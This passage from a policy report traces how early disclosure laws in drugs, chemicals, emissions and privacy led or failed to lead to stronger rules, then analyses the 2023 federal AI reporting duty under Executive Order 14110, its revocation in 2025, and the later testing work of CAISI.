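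The inventory may have contributed to a stronger law. In the twenty years before 1990, EPA had set national standards for only seven toxic air pollutants. In 1989 it published the inventory's first results, which showed that factories released more than two billion pounds of toxic chemicals into the air each year. The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 then listed 189 pollutants and ordered EPA to set limits for the industries that emitted them. Fraas and Egorenkov (2018), in *Retrospective Analyses Are Hard*, studied five of the costliest early rules under these amendments. They estimated that printing and publishing plants and pulp and paper plants made important reductions after EPA published its final rules but before they took effect.

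Binding limits followed the disclosure law by only four years, but Congress had tried to revise the Clean Air Act through most of the 1980s, mainly because of acid rain and smog. The inventory gave legislators figures for one part of a law that many of them already wanted, so it probably shaped that part more than it helped the law pass.

The inventory itself remained a disclosure programme. In *Toxics Release Inventory*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a group that opposes much regulation, Logomasini (2010) considers the programme seriously flawed. In 2006 EPA let more factories use a shorter, less detailed form, but Congress reversed this in 2009. By then the inventory had enough users, including journalists, state officials and local campaigners, for its supporters to defend it successfully.

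### The greenhouse gas reporting programme

Congress ordered EPA to create the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program in a spending act of December 2007, without a disaster to prompt it, and EPA issued the rule in October 2009. The rule generally applies to facilities that emit at least 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide or the equivalent in other gases each year, and to suppliers of fuels and industrial gases. About 8,200 sites report annually, according to EPA's *Reconsideration of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* (2025). EPA estimates the total cost at $303 million a year, of which oil and gas companies pay $256 million.

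Publishing emissions data seems to have reduced emissions somewhat. Tomar (2019), in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, found that facilities cut emissions by 7.9% after the EPA published their data. Companies compared themselves with their competitors, apparently because they were worried about future legislation. Measuring emissions without publishing them seemed to make no difference. If AI companies respond similarly, a duty to report confidentially will change their conduct less than a duty to publish, and either will have more effect while a stronger law seems likely.

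Yang, Muller and Liang (2021), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, found a similar 7% fall in emission rates at power plants that had to report, compared with plants that did not. But according to NBER's *Emissions Disclosure Requirements Lower CO₂ Output* (2021), emissions rose by at least 25% at some small exempt plants, and there was evidence that firms shifted emissions to plants outside the programme. Such shifting makes the law look more effective than it is, because it lowers emissions at the reporting plants and raises them at the plants used for comparison. A compute threshold could similarly tempt AI companies to train models just below it.

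Over fifteen years, the government used the data for more than reporting. EPA drew on them in setting limits for new oil and gas facilities and for landfills in 2016, and for power plants in 2024. The tax authorities refer to the programme in their rules on credits for storing carbon dioxide underground. In 2022 Congress passed a charge on excess methane from oil and gas facilities, based on the emissions they report. Without the existing data, the government would have needed to set up a reporting system before it could charge anyone. The charge fits the capacity claim, though it came thirteen years after the reporting rule.

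Most of these stronger measures did not last. In March 2025 President Trump signed a resolution overturning EPA's rule for collecting the methane charge, and in July Congress postponed the charge itself until 2034. In September 2026 EPA (2026) announced the repeal of most of the 2024 limits on power plants and proposed to remove all remaining greenhouse gas standards for the sector. The reporting programme had helped officials design rules, but it did not stop a government that opposed those rules from undoing them.

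The programme itself is now at risk. In September 2025 EPA proposed to end reporting for 46 of its 47 categories of source and to suspend it for most of the oil and gas industry until 2034. EPA (2025) justified this partly by stating that the programme "is not directly related to a potential regulation." EPA argues that the Clean Air Act lets it collect information only for purposes such as setting standards and finding violations, and that it has never used most of this information for those purposes. It also argues that, even if the law allows the collection, it may choose to stop because it no longer considers the information necessary.

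This argument is a warning for supporters of AI reporting, who recommend collecting information before anyone knows which rules it will support. If the legal authority for a reporting duty depends on its usefulness for regulation, officials who never regulate give their successors a reason to end the reporting.

The programme's legal basis also mattered. When EPA issued the rule in 2009, it relied on its general authority to collect information and stated that it could have acted without the instruction from Congress. The agency now uses that choice to argue that Congress never required continuous reporting. It proposes only to suspend most of the oil and gas reporting, however, because the later law on the methane charge depends on it. This difference supports the view that reporting duties last longer when the legislature writes them into law.

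The programme was still legally in force in October 2026, but companies had not yet had to submit their reports for 2025. EPA first moved the deadline from March to October 2026 (EPA, *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025*, 2026). On 8 October EPA (2026) moved it again, to 10 March 2027, while it continued to consider the proposal. Officials can therefore delay data by a year without repealing anything.

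Some companies covered by the programme defend it. *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data* (Santarsiero, 2026) reports that many oil and gas companies publicly urged EPA to keep the programme while the industry privately lobbied to weaken its methane rules. EPA had revised those rules in 2024 to require more accurate measurement, and one consultant predicted that some companies' reported emissions would rise four- to tenfold. Edward Maibach, a climate communication researcher, told Santarsiero that oil and gas executives will always prefer weak rules they already comply with to no rules. Support from such companies may keep a reporting law in force, but they can be expected to resist stricter requirements.

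### What separated the laws that grew from those that stalled

The table compares how long each law took to lead to a major further step. For Virginia, that step is a stricter law in another state.

| First law | Later step | Years | What prompted the later step | Use of earlier staff, data or procedures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug labelling, 1906 | Safety review, 1938 | 32 | Deaths from an untested medicine | The FDA argued for the new law and enforced it |
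| Drug safety review, 1938 | Proof of effectiveness, 1962 | 24 | Thalidomide | An FDA reviewer had delayed the drug |
| Vienna Convention, 1985 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 2 | Planned talks and news of ozone loss | Governments continued the same negotiations |
| Toxic Substances Control Act, 1976 | Reform, 2016 | 40 | State and European laws, and industry support | EPA used its existing staff and priority list |
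| Toxics Release Inventory, 1986 | Limits on toxic air pollutants, 1990 | 4 | A long effort to revise the Clean Air Act | Legislators had the first national totals |
| Greenhouse gas reporting, 2009 | Methane charge, 2022 (now postponed to 2034) | 13 | A climate and budget law | Congress based the charge on reported data |
| Virginia privacy law, 2021 | Maryland's stricter limits on data collection, 2024 | 3 | Maryland legislators wanted stronger protection | Maryland reused much of the structure |

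Disasters explain the timing of drug law better than anything the FDA did. They led to new laws because the harm was sudden, the victims were easy to identify, and the cause was soon clear. Asbestos has killed far more Americans than Elixir Sulfanilamide, but its victims die decades after exposure, usually one at a time. Congress took forty years to fix the law that had failed to control asbestos. In the bargaining model, a sudden disaster raises the pivotal voter's preferred strictness enough to make the first law almost irrelevant.

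This means that a series of small AI harms might not lead to a stronger law, even if the total harm were large. A single clear accident could, but only if it were small enough for the government to survive and learn from. Incident reports might help officials identify the cause quickly, which would make an accident more likely to lead to a useful law.

An agency's power to update its rules helped in several cases, but only when the agency could use it in practice. The chemicals act gave EPA authority to restrict almost any chemical, but the burden of proof on the agency made that authority nearly worthless. The 1938 drug law instead required companies to produce evidence of safety before they could sell a new drug. Kelsey could therefore refuse to approve thalidomide because the company's evidence was inadequate, without having to prove that the drug was dangerous.

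This difference matters more than how strict a law looks when it passes. If New York later let officials stop the release of a model after proving that it posed an unreasonable risk, they might be in EPA's position with asbestos, facing companies that knew far more than they did. If the law instead made companies show that a model was safe enough, officials could act on gaps in the evidence. That would require standards for what counts as enough evidence, and nobody has good standards for frontier AI yet.

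Exemptions for existing products slowed the control of chemicals more than that of drugs. The 1938 act required no safety evidence for drugs already on the market, but most later treatments were new, so the law gradually covered more of what doctors prescribed. The 1962 amendments also applied to drugs approved since 1938, and the FDA eventually removed hundreds of ineffective products. Industrial chemicals stay in use much longer than drugs. The exemption for existing chemicals also gave companies a reason to keep using old, untested ones, since introducing a new one meant dealing with EPA.

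AI is closer to drugs in this respect, because companies replace their main models within months. An exemption for existing models would soon matter little for models that companies run on their own computers. It would matter more for models that anyone can download, which may stay in use for years after a company stops supporting them.

The chemicals act of 1976 generally preempted state rules only where EPA had acted, and EPA rarely acted, so states remained free to restrict chemicals themselves. Their laws gave companies a reason to accept a stronger federal act in exchange for more uniform rules. If the 1976 act had overridden state laws completely, companies would already have had uniform rules and much less reason to negotiate.

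In a related example from privacy law, a committee of the House of Representatives approved a federal bill by 53 votes to 2 in July 2022. The bill would have given consumers a limited right to sue but overridden most state privacy laws. California officials objected to losing their state's stronger law, and the bill never reached a vote in the full House. Strong state laws can therefore make a federal compromise more attractive to industry but also harder to pass. Once a modest federal law overrides state laws, however, industry already has uniform rules, and advocates of a stronger law can no longer offer them in exchange for concessions.

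Planning the next step also seems to help. The Vienna negotiators set a target date for a protocol, and the protocol included a procedure for tightening its own limits. None of the American first laws planned for binding restrictions in this way. Conditions written in advance, like those that Winter and Bullock recommend for AI, would serve the same purpose. But the ozone plan was also easier to carry out because few companies made CFCs, and they could make money from substitutes that were within reach.

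### How far the chosen cases can be trusted

Historians and campaigners remember drug law because it became powerful, and the chemicals act because it failed for so long. Few people write about the hundreds of minor labelling and registration laws that led to nothing. Leaving them out makes first laws look more influential than they usually are, whether in helping stronger laws pass or in blocking them.

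Looking only at the Vienna Convention and other ozone treaties would make framework agreements seem far more reliable than they are. Governments used a similar approach for climate change with much less success. They adopted a framework convention in 1992 and, in 1997, the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding targets for industrialised countries. The United States never ratified the protocol, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country set its own target.

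Disasters might also have led to stronger laws if no weaker law had come first. In 1901 contaminated diphtheria antitoxin killed thirteen children in St. Louis. Congress responded in 1902 by requiring makers of such products to have licences and accept inspections, although there was no earlier federal labelling law. FDA training slides on the history of drug regulation list annual licensing and regular inspections among the results. In 1906 Congress chose a much weaker law for ordinary medicines. A supporter of the lock-in claim could argue that this law satisfied Congress for a generation, and that licensing for all drugs might otherwise have come before 1938. Nobody can test that, and the powerful patent medicine industry opposed stricter rules in any case.

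Britain is a partial comparison for the 1962 American reforms. It had no general legal requirement for safety review of new drugs when companies began selling thalidomide there in 1958. After the disaster, the government set up a voluntary review system in 1963, and Parliament passed a law in 1968 that required medicines to have licences. Britain therefore reached compulsory review without an equivalent of the 1938 American law. But licensing began only in 1971, and hundreds of British children had been born with injuries from thalidomide. This suggests that an earlier safety law may matter more for how much harm it prevents in the meantime than for whether a country eventually regulates.

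A better test would follow every first law that a group of legislatures passed in a given period, including the forgotten ones, for twenty or thirty years. Researchers would then compare those policy areas with similar ones where a first bill narrowly failed. Even this comparison could mislead, because legislatures tend to pass first laws on problems that already worry people, and the same worry can produce the second law.

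## The federal reporting duty of 2023 and its revocation

President Biden created a national AI reporting duty with Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. The order was in force for almost fifteen months, but official documents describe only one collection of reports, a survey the Commerce Department sent out in January 2024. The department never finished the rule that would have made reporting regular.

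### What the order required

Section 4.2 of the order, published in the Federal Register (2023), gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to. The order defined these as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Its examples were models that help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automate powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control by deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

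Companies had to describe the training they were doing or planning, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers. They had to state who owned and held each model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs) and how they protected the weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour. Until the government issued guidance on these tests, companies had to report the results of any they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication.

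Section 4.2 did not require anyone to run tests, so a developer that had run none could truthfully say it had nothing to report. Kolt and colleagues warn about this incentive problem.

The order also set thresholds, which the Secretary could later replace. The duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower, presumably because a small specialised model might still help someone make a biological weapon.

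Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power. A cluster qualified if its machines were in a single data centre, were linked at more than 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. Such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about twelve days at full capacity, or in about five weeks at a third of it. Officials could therefore learn from the reports where someone was able to train a covered model, even if nobody there had yet planned to.

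Another part of section 4.2 required the Secretary to propose rules under which American cloud companies would report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model that could assist cyberattacks. Its legal basis was emergency economic powers and a national emergency over cyberattacks that President Obama had declared in 2015.

### Borrowing a defence law

Congress had not passed a law requiring AI developers to report, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950. Presidents have mostly used this act to put urgent orders ahead of other customers' orders and to finance the production of scarce goods. It also lets the president demand reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony when needed to administer the act. It expressly extends this power to studies of whether American industry can support the national defence.

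The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, already surveyed defence industries about matters such as employment, supply chains and research, under a power that Congress created during the Korean War. It sent out its AI survey on 26 January 2024, 88 days after Biden signed the order. This gives the capacity claim some support, since an office that already ran industry surveys was able to start questioning AI developers quickly.

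### What the government collected

In its proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security says the January survey was mandatory and went to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. In its press release on the rule, the bureau calls the survey a "pilot survey." Both descriptions fit, since companies had to answer and the bureau was also preparing for regular reports.

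In a fact sheet of 29 January 2024, archived by the American Presidency Project, the White House announced that the government had used the act to compel developers to report vital information. The survey had gone out only three days earlier. Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024) records that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was still describing the use of the act as in preparation that day. The fact sheet therefore shows that the government had demanded answers, but does little to show that it had received them all.

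Better evidence comes from October 2024, when the Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* reported that companies had told the department about their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and their large computing clusters. The White House's *Fact Sheet Key AI Accomplishments in the Year Since the Biden-Harris Administration's* (2024) repeats this. Neither document names a company, gives the number of replies, or describes anything officials learned or did as a result.

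In its comment on the proposed rule, the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024), a trade group with nearly 400 members, asked the bureau to refine its survey questions on benchmark scores and tests for dangerous capabilities. It also asked the bureau to focus less on whether a company would "pause" development, and to recognise that outside evaluators do not usually decide whether a model is fit for release. The survey therefore seems to have covered how companies make safety decisions as well as how much computing power they use.

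No official document discussed here identifies a model that had crossed the threshold of 10^26 operations by September 2024, and these documents do not settle whether one did so before the revocation. The proposed rule states that this threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use", and estimates that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models or clusters. Trade groups later quoted the upper figure, and one treated it as the estimate. Official statements can give the impression that several models had crossed the threshold, but a company could report planned models or clusters without having trained a model above it. This largely resolves the apparent conflict with the proposed rule.

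They also do not show what happened to the answers after January 2025. The Defense Production Act bars officials from disclosing such information unless the president decides that keeping it secret would harm the national defence. That protection comes from the statute, so it did not end with Biden's order. Trump's revocation order contains no instruction to delete the answers, return them or keep using them.

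### The rule that never took effect

On 11 September 2024 the bureau published its proposal for regular reporting. It kept the main threshold but changed several other terms.

| | Executive order, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Most models | More than 10^26 operations in training | The same |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
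| Computing clusters | One data centre, links above 100 gigabits per second, capacity of 10^20 operations per second | Links above 300 gigabits per second, capacity above 10^20 operations per second, no requirement of a single data centre |
| Timing | "Ongoing", with no fixed dates | Every quarter, including plans for the next six months |

The change to the cluster test raised the required network speed, which excluded some clusters with slower connections. It also dropped the single-site condition, so a company could not avoid reporting by spreading its machines over neighbouring buildings with fast links between them.

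Suppose a company planned in early April to start training a covered model in August. It would have had to notify the bureau by email no later than 15 April. If the bureau sent its questions on 1 May, the company would have had until 31 May to answer, and then seven days to answer any request for clarification. Officials could have known about the model, its security and the planned training two months before it began. New York's incident reports, by contrast, reach officials after something has gone wrong.

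The questions had to cover the topics in Biden's order but could go beyond them, so the rule combined a reporting duty with a power to gather information. It would not have let officials stop the training.

A company that no longer had anything to report would have had to confirm this for seven more quarters. This would have let officials tell whether a developer had stopped large-scale training or had only stopped responding.

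Under the rule, a company that decided on 16 April to begin a large training run the following week could have waited until 15 July to disclose it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2024) pointed out this gap and recommended that companies report such unexpected runs promptly, for example within a week. It warned that developers might otherwise time risky training to begin just after a report.

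### Complaints about the details

The bureau estimated that the companies would together spend 5,000 hours a year on reporting, roughly the working time of two and a half employees. Trade groups divided this by 15 companies to get 333 hours each and argued that the true figure would be much higher. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024) explains that each report would need work from the staff responsible for computing, testing, business forecasts and legal advice.

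The Chamber was also wrong to call 333 hours the bureau's maximum for each company. It is the lowest average the estimate allows, because the bureau expected at most 15 companies. With the five companies that Winter and Bullock estimate, the average would have been 1,000 hours, about half of one employee's working year. Even several times that would be a small cost for a company able to train a frontier model. In its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), the Center for AI Policy also considered the cost minimal compared with the cost of developing such models.

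Industry groups asked for less frequent reports. The Chamber wanted them once a year, while SIIA and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) would have accepted one or two a year. CCIA (2024) also wanted 60 days to answer follow-up questions, a simpler form for clusters that had not changed, and consultation on the questionnaire. None of the three asked the bureau to drop the duty. They accepted that the government could collect the information and argued about how much it should collect, how often and how securely.

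Nearly a year after Biden's order, the bureau proposed to receive notifications by email, which both critics and supporters of the rule thought unsafe for secret material. SIIA and CCIA considered email inadequate, and SIIA gave the example of a sender who emails an encrypted file and then its password in a separate message, so that anyone who breaks into the inbox can open the file. The Center for AI Policy supported the duty but also wanted an encrypted platform for sharing files.

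Supporters mostly asked the bureau to expand the rule. MIRI wanted the government to collect details of each cluster's customers and of how quickly its operator could shut it down, partly so that officials could halt dangerous AI development. The Future of Life Institute's *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for* (Chaudhry 2024) asked for a confidential channel for employees and a registry of chips. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* also proposed letting company staff and third parties report voluntarily. Such channels would have helped the bureau check what companies reported.

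Not all the requests fit a simple division between industry and safety groups. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule*, asked for different reporting terms for open-source models, which anyone can download, so that the rule would not disadvantage them.

### The dispute over legal authority

Opposition to the legal basis began before any company had received the survey. Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023) reports that Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican chair of a House committee, called Biden's use of the Defense Production Act inconsistent and concerning. AllSides' *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024) reports that the next month technology lobbyists, Republican lawmakers and conservative activists were trying to weaken the order by attacking its use of emergency powers.

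Mehra (2025) sets out the legal argument most fully in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the Mercatus Center, a research centre that generally favours markets over regulation. Mehra accepts that the act's broad information clause would give a president considerable discretion, but argues that it covers only information needed to administer the act, which is meant to make critical goods and services available for national defence. Presidents had used the act for weapons, minerals, vaccines and other tangible supplies. AI was not in short supply, and the reports seemed better suited to preparing future regulation than to securing production.

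Mehra also thought a court might apply the major questions doctrine, under which courts hesitate to read vague statutes as granting powers of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court had used the doctrine against agencies, and Mehra suggested that judges could extend it to a president's order.

The government had a reasonable answer. The act expressly permits studies of industry's ability to support national defence, and the proposed rule gave four defence-related reasons. Officials needed to know whether suitable models would be available to military suppliers, whether those models were reliable, whether attackers could disable or manipulate them, and whether adversaries could use them to make weapons. Mehra's examples of unrelated aims, such as labelling AI content and preventing discrimination, come from the order's general statements of purpose, whereas Section 4.2 itself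 refers to national defence and critical infrastructure.

No court had ruled on the duty when Trump revoked it. The January survey would have been harder to challenge successfully than a broad AI safety code, because asking an industry questions is close to what the act expressly allows. The proposed rule was more vulnerable to a challenge because it would have required permanent quarterly reports on self-replication and evasion of human control, which were further from the bureau's earlier surveys.

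This dispute complicates the capacity claim. Mehra objects to the AI reports partly because they seemed to serve future rules, while EPA objects to greenhouse gas reports partly because it has not used most of them to regulate. An early reporting duty can be open to either objection if it rests on a general power that Congress granted for another purpose. A statute with the stated purpose of preparing for future AI risks would answer both objections.

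### How the duty ended

Trump had promised during the campaign to repeal Biden's order, and Section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148 did so in one line. Trump's order, reproduced in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), lists the revoked actions, which he later counted as 78 orders and memoranda. Its introduction criticises diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism", but does not mention AI or the Defense Production Act.

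Three days later, in Executive Order 14179 (reproduced by CustomsMobile), Trump gave a reason that did concern AI, describing the policies he was targeting as barriers to American AI innovation. He told officials to review all government actions taken under Biden's order and, where appropriate, to suspend, revise or rescind any that obstructed American dominance in AI.

Trump had also frozen unfinished regulations. This paused the reporting rule until the new administration reviewed it, according to Robusto's *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next*, an explainer from Americans for Responsible Innovation. Robusto thought the rule was unlikely to survive unchanged because some Republicans in Congress rejected its legal basis.

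The bureau had published the proposal more than ten months after Biden's order. Comments closed on 11 October 2024, which left the bureau 101 days to study them, write a final rule and bring it into force before the order was revoked. No company ever had to file a quarterly report.

A final rule might have lasted longer, but Congress can overturn recent rules by resolution, as it did in early 2025 with EPA's rule on the methane charge, and it could have done the same to a rule finished in late 2024. The new administration could also have begun the ordinary process of repeal. In the meantime, the bureau would still have written the questions, so unwilling officials could have asked for very little.

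### Three explanations for the loss

The revocation has three possible explanations. Reporting duties may be fragile in general, because their burden on companies is visible while their benefits are uncertain and often secret. Executive orders may be fragile whatever they require. Or this duty may have been vulnerable because it depended on a disputed use of a defence law.

The speed of the revocation and the range of other policies on the list support the explanation about executive orders. Trump revoked Biden's reporting duty along with measures on officials' ethics, refugees, voting and energy. The list includes 67 of Biden's 162 executive orders, about two fifths, and most had nothing to do with company reporting. Trump might have revoked Biden's AI order that day even if it had only funded research.

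But legal form cannot fully explain the revocation, since most of Biden's orders survived that first day. One was a second AI order, signed on 14 January 2025 to speed up the building of data centres. Trump left it in place until 23 July, then replaced it with an order that also promoted data centres. Much of the purpose of Biden's order therefore survived, whereas nothing similar replaced the reporting duty.

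An order can also outlast the president who signed it. Biden left in force Trump's 2020 order requiring federal agencies to list their own uses of AI. That order also imposed a reporting duty, but on government agencies, which cannot lobby against it as companies can. So whether a successor keeps an order seems to depend partly on its content. Biden's reporting duty was easy to revoke because it was imposed by order, and the next president did not want it.

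The evidence that the legal basis was decisive is weaker. Critics attacked that basis for more than a year, and their objections may have made it harder to win support in Congress. But Trump did not need a legal argument to revoke the order and did not give one. By comparison, the part of section 4.2 on cloud companies rested on a different law and a declared emergency that Trump kept in force, and it targeted foreign users, a less partisan concern. Yet the Biden administration also left the cloud rule unfinished, and the same revocation and freeze stopped both it and the reporting rule.

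Later conduct makes it even less likely that the Trump administration was worried about stretching the Defense Production Act. In February 2026, news outlets reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had threatened to use the act against Anthropic unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms. Democratic senators Warren and Kim condemned the reported threat in *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA*. Forcing a company to change its terms would be far more intrusive than asking it questions. This evidence is indirect, though, because a threat made in 2026 cannot establish why different officials wrote the revocation in January 2025.

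The reported threat also shows a practical risk of basing AI reporting on this law. Warren and Kim warned that using the act against American companies would destroy bipartisan support for a strong act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). If that happened, an AI reporting duty that depended on the act could lose support because of an unrelated dispute.

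### Whether a statute would have survived

If the duty had been set by statute, Trump could not have ended it by executive order, but officials might still have stopped collecting useful reports. EPA has postponed greenhouse gas reporting for a year although the programme remains legally in force, and an unwilling Commerce Department might have done the same with AI reporting.

The revocation of Biden's order in January 2025 ended the instruction to use the Defense Production Act for AI reporting, but the president kept the power under that statute to request industry studies. The revocation also left in place the 2012 order that delegated this power to the Commerce Department, so the department did not need a new law to survey AI companies again. Mehra suggested that Trump could lawfully require the companies to disclose security vulnerabilities if his order addressed specific foreign threats.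 A statute that allows officials to demand reports, but does not require them to, would let a later government stop demanding them.

A more durable statute would place the duty directly on companies, set the main contents and deadlines of reports, and fund an office to read the reports. New York's law has most of these features. Congress would also need to avoid giving the duty an early expiry date. The Defense Production Act, the law behind Biden's order, needs periodic renewal, and Congress let it lapse in 1990.

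The Center for AI Policy urged Congress in October 2024 to authorise the reporting duty explicitly, but Congress seemed unlikely to do so. Mehra counted more than 120 AI bills in Congress, of which only a handful had become law, mostly as parts of larger bills that promoted research. Without Biden's order in 2023, there would probably have been no reporting duty.

An executive order was easier to revoke than a statute, but it may still have been the better choice. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Congress had a 10% chance of passing a reporting statute in time and the statute was certain to survive the election, while an order had a 50% chance of surviving it. The order then gave a 50% chance that a reporting duty would still be in force in 2025, compared with 10% for the statute. The order would also have been in force before the election. A president could issue the order and also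 ask Congress for a statute, though the order might make legislators think the problem was already solved.

There is little sign that Biden's order had that effect. It did not satisfy Congress, Republicans criticized it, and supporters of stronger rules kept asking for more. After it was revoked, California and New York adopted the same threshold of 10^26 operations, which fits the claim that early measures become templates. Both states also wrote new duties, so the order's influence on their definitions does not mean that it limited what they could require.

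### Why so few people defended it

Once in place, a reporting requirement can gain defenders among the people who use its data, as the Toxics Release Inventory did because its data were public. The AI reports were secret, so nobody outside government could use them for research, journalism or campaigning. Even researchers who supported the duty could not name a danger it had uncovered.

The duty also offered companies little in return. They had to answer questionnaires and risk their secrets leaking from the government. The AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department's testing body, instead worked with companies on tests and standards that could help them improve and sell their products. Robusto notes that more than 45 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon, had asked Congress to authorise the institute. A company could sincerely support it without minding when the reporting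 duty ended.

Companies had not invested much in regular reporting either, so they had little past spending to protect. The quarterly system never started, its questionnaire had not been finalized, and by the autumn of 2024 companies knew that a Trump victory would probably end it. It therefore made sense to put off paying for a permanent reporting team.

Supporters had no vote at which to defend the duty, because a new president could revoke it without the consent of companies, campaigners or Congress. They did have warning, since Trump had announced the plan before the election. Some safety groups had made clear that they considered reporting insufficient. They might have fought harder for a measure that required safety tests, although it would have attracted stronger opposition.

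The revocation counts against the idea that a reporting duty automatically builds support for itself. It is much weaker evidence about a mature programme with public data, an established staff and companies that have adapted to it. Fifteen months may have been too short to build support, especially since companies had received the survey less than a year before the revocation.

### A comparison that could separate the explanations

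Researchers could begin with all 162 of Biden's executive orders, not just those that Trump revoked. For each one, they would record whether it required companies to report information, whether an agency had finished a rule, whether opponents disputed its legal basis, and whether Trump revoked it or replaced it with something similar. If orders with reporting duties were revoked no more often than others on equally partisan subjects, the reporting duties probably did not prompt the revocations. If disputed legal authority predicted revocation even among orders with similar aims, Mehra's objection would look more important.

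That study would not test whether statutes last longer, because it would include only orders. To test that, researchers would need to follow similar reporting duties, some created by order and some by statute, through a change of governing party. They would have to count a duty as surviving only if companies still reported and officials still used the reports, since otherwise an unenforced statute would count as a success.

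Even then, statutes would have an advantage unrelated to their legal form. Presidents often issue orders because they cannot get a bill through Congress, so duties created by order tend to be more divisive from the start. A fairer comparison would match statutes that passed by a few votes with orders that presidents issued after a similar bill narrowly failed. Those cases are rare in AI policy, so researchers would have to look for most of them in fields such as labour, energy and government contracting.

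## What federal capacity remained after the revocation

The revocation of Biden's order in January 2025 ended the federal reporting duty but left the government's main AI testing body, the AI Safety Institute, in place. Robusto explains that the Commerce Department created the institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), under legal authority the department already had. Many people nevertheless connected the institute with the order, since the two were announced within days of each other. Revoking the order weakened the political case for the institute but didn't close it, and its staff could keep working until someone told them to stop.

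Robusto expected the new administration to rename the institute and emphasise innovation and American leadership. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did both, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that national security had been used as a cover for censorship and regulation. But CAISI stayed within NIST, and its job was to test models under voluntary agreements with their developers.

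Lutnick told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. He also told it to compare American AI with that of rival countries, look for hidden malicious behaviour in rivals' systems, and oppose foreign rules that would burden American companies. The department's list of risks leaves out models that evade human control, which Biden's order had given as an example of dangerous models. CAISI's staff could still study that risk.

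MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described the change as continuing the institute's core mission and credited support from industry, the public and both parties. The department's statement gives no staff or budget figures, so it does not show how many of the institute's experts stayed. Winter and Bullock's comparison with the far better funded British institute suggests that CAISI remained small.

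### What CAISI tests

In August 2024, the institute had signed its first testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The agreements gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after release. CAISI later renegotiated them to match the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the total to five.

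By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with some or all safeguards removed. This matters because a model that refuses to help with an attack may still be capable of helping, and an attacker may find a way around the refusal. Experts from other agencies can join the tests through a task force that CAISI convenes, and the new agreements allow testing in classified facilities.

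The public has seen little of this work. CAISI published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for publishing test results.

CAISI's access goes deeper than the revoked duty did in one respect, because its staff can test the model themselves instead of relying on the company's results. Testing also gives them practice that reading reports would not.

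### The order of June 2026

Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 changed the White House's attitude. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director met technology companies and trade groups soon afterwards to discuss the security risks. Officials were considering whether to require the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them.

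Trump asked for much less in the executive order he signed on 2 June. An earlier draft had proposed that companies voluntarily give the government access to their models for 90 days before release. The final version cut this to 30 days, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and protects military networks, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask officials whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical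 infrastructure. The order rules out using this process to create a compulsory licensing system.

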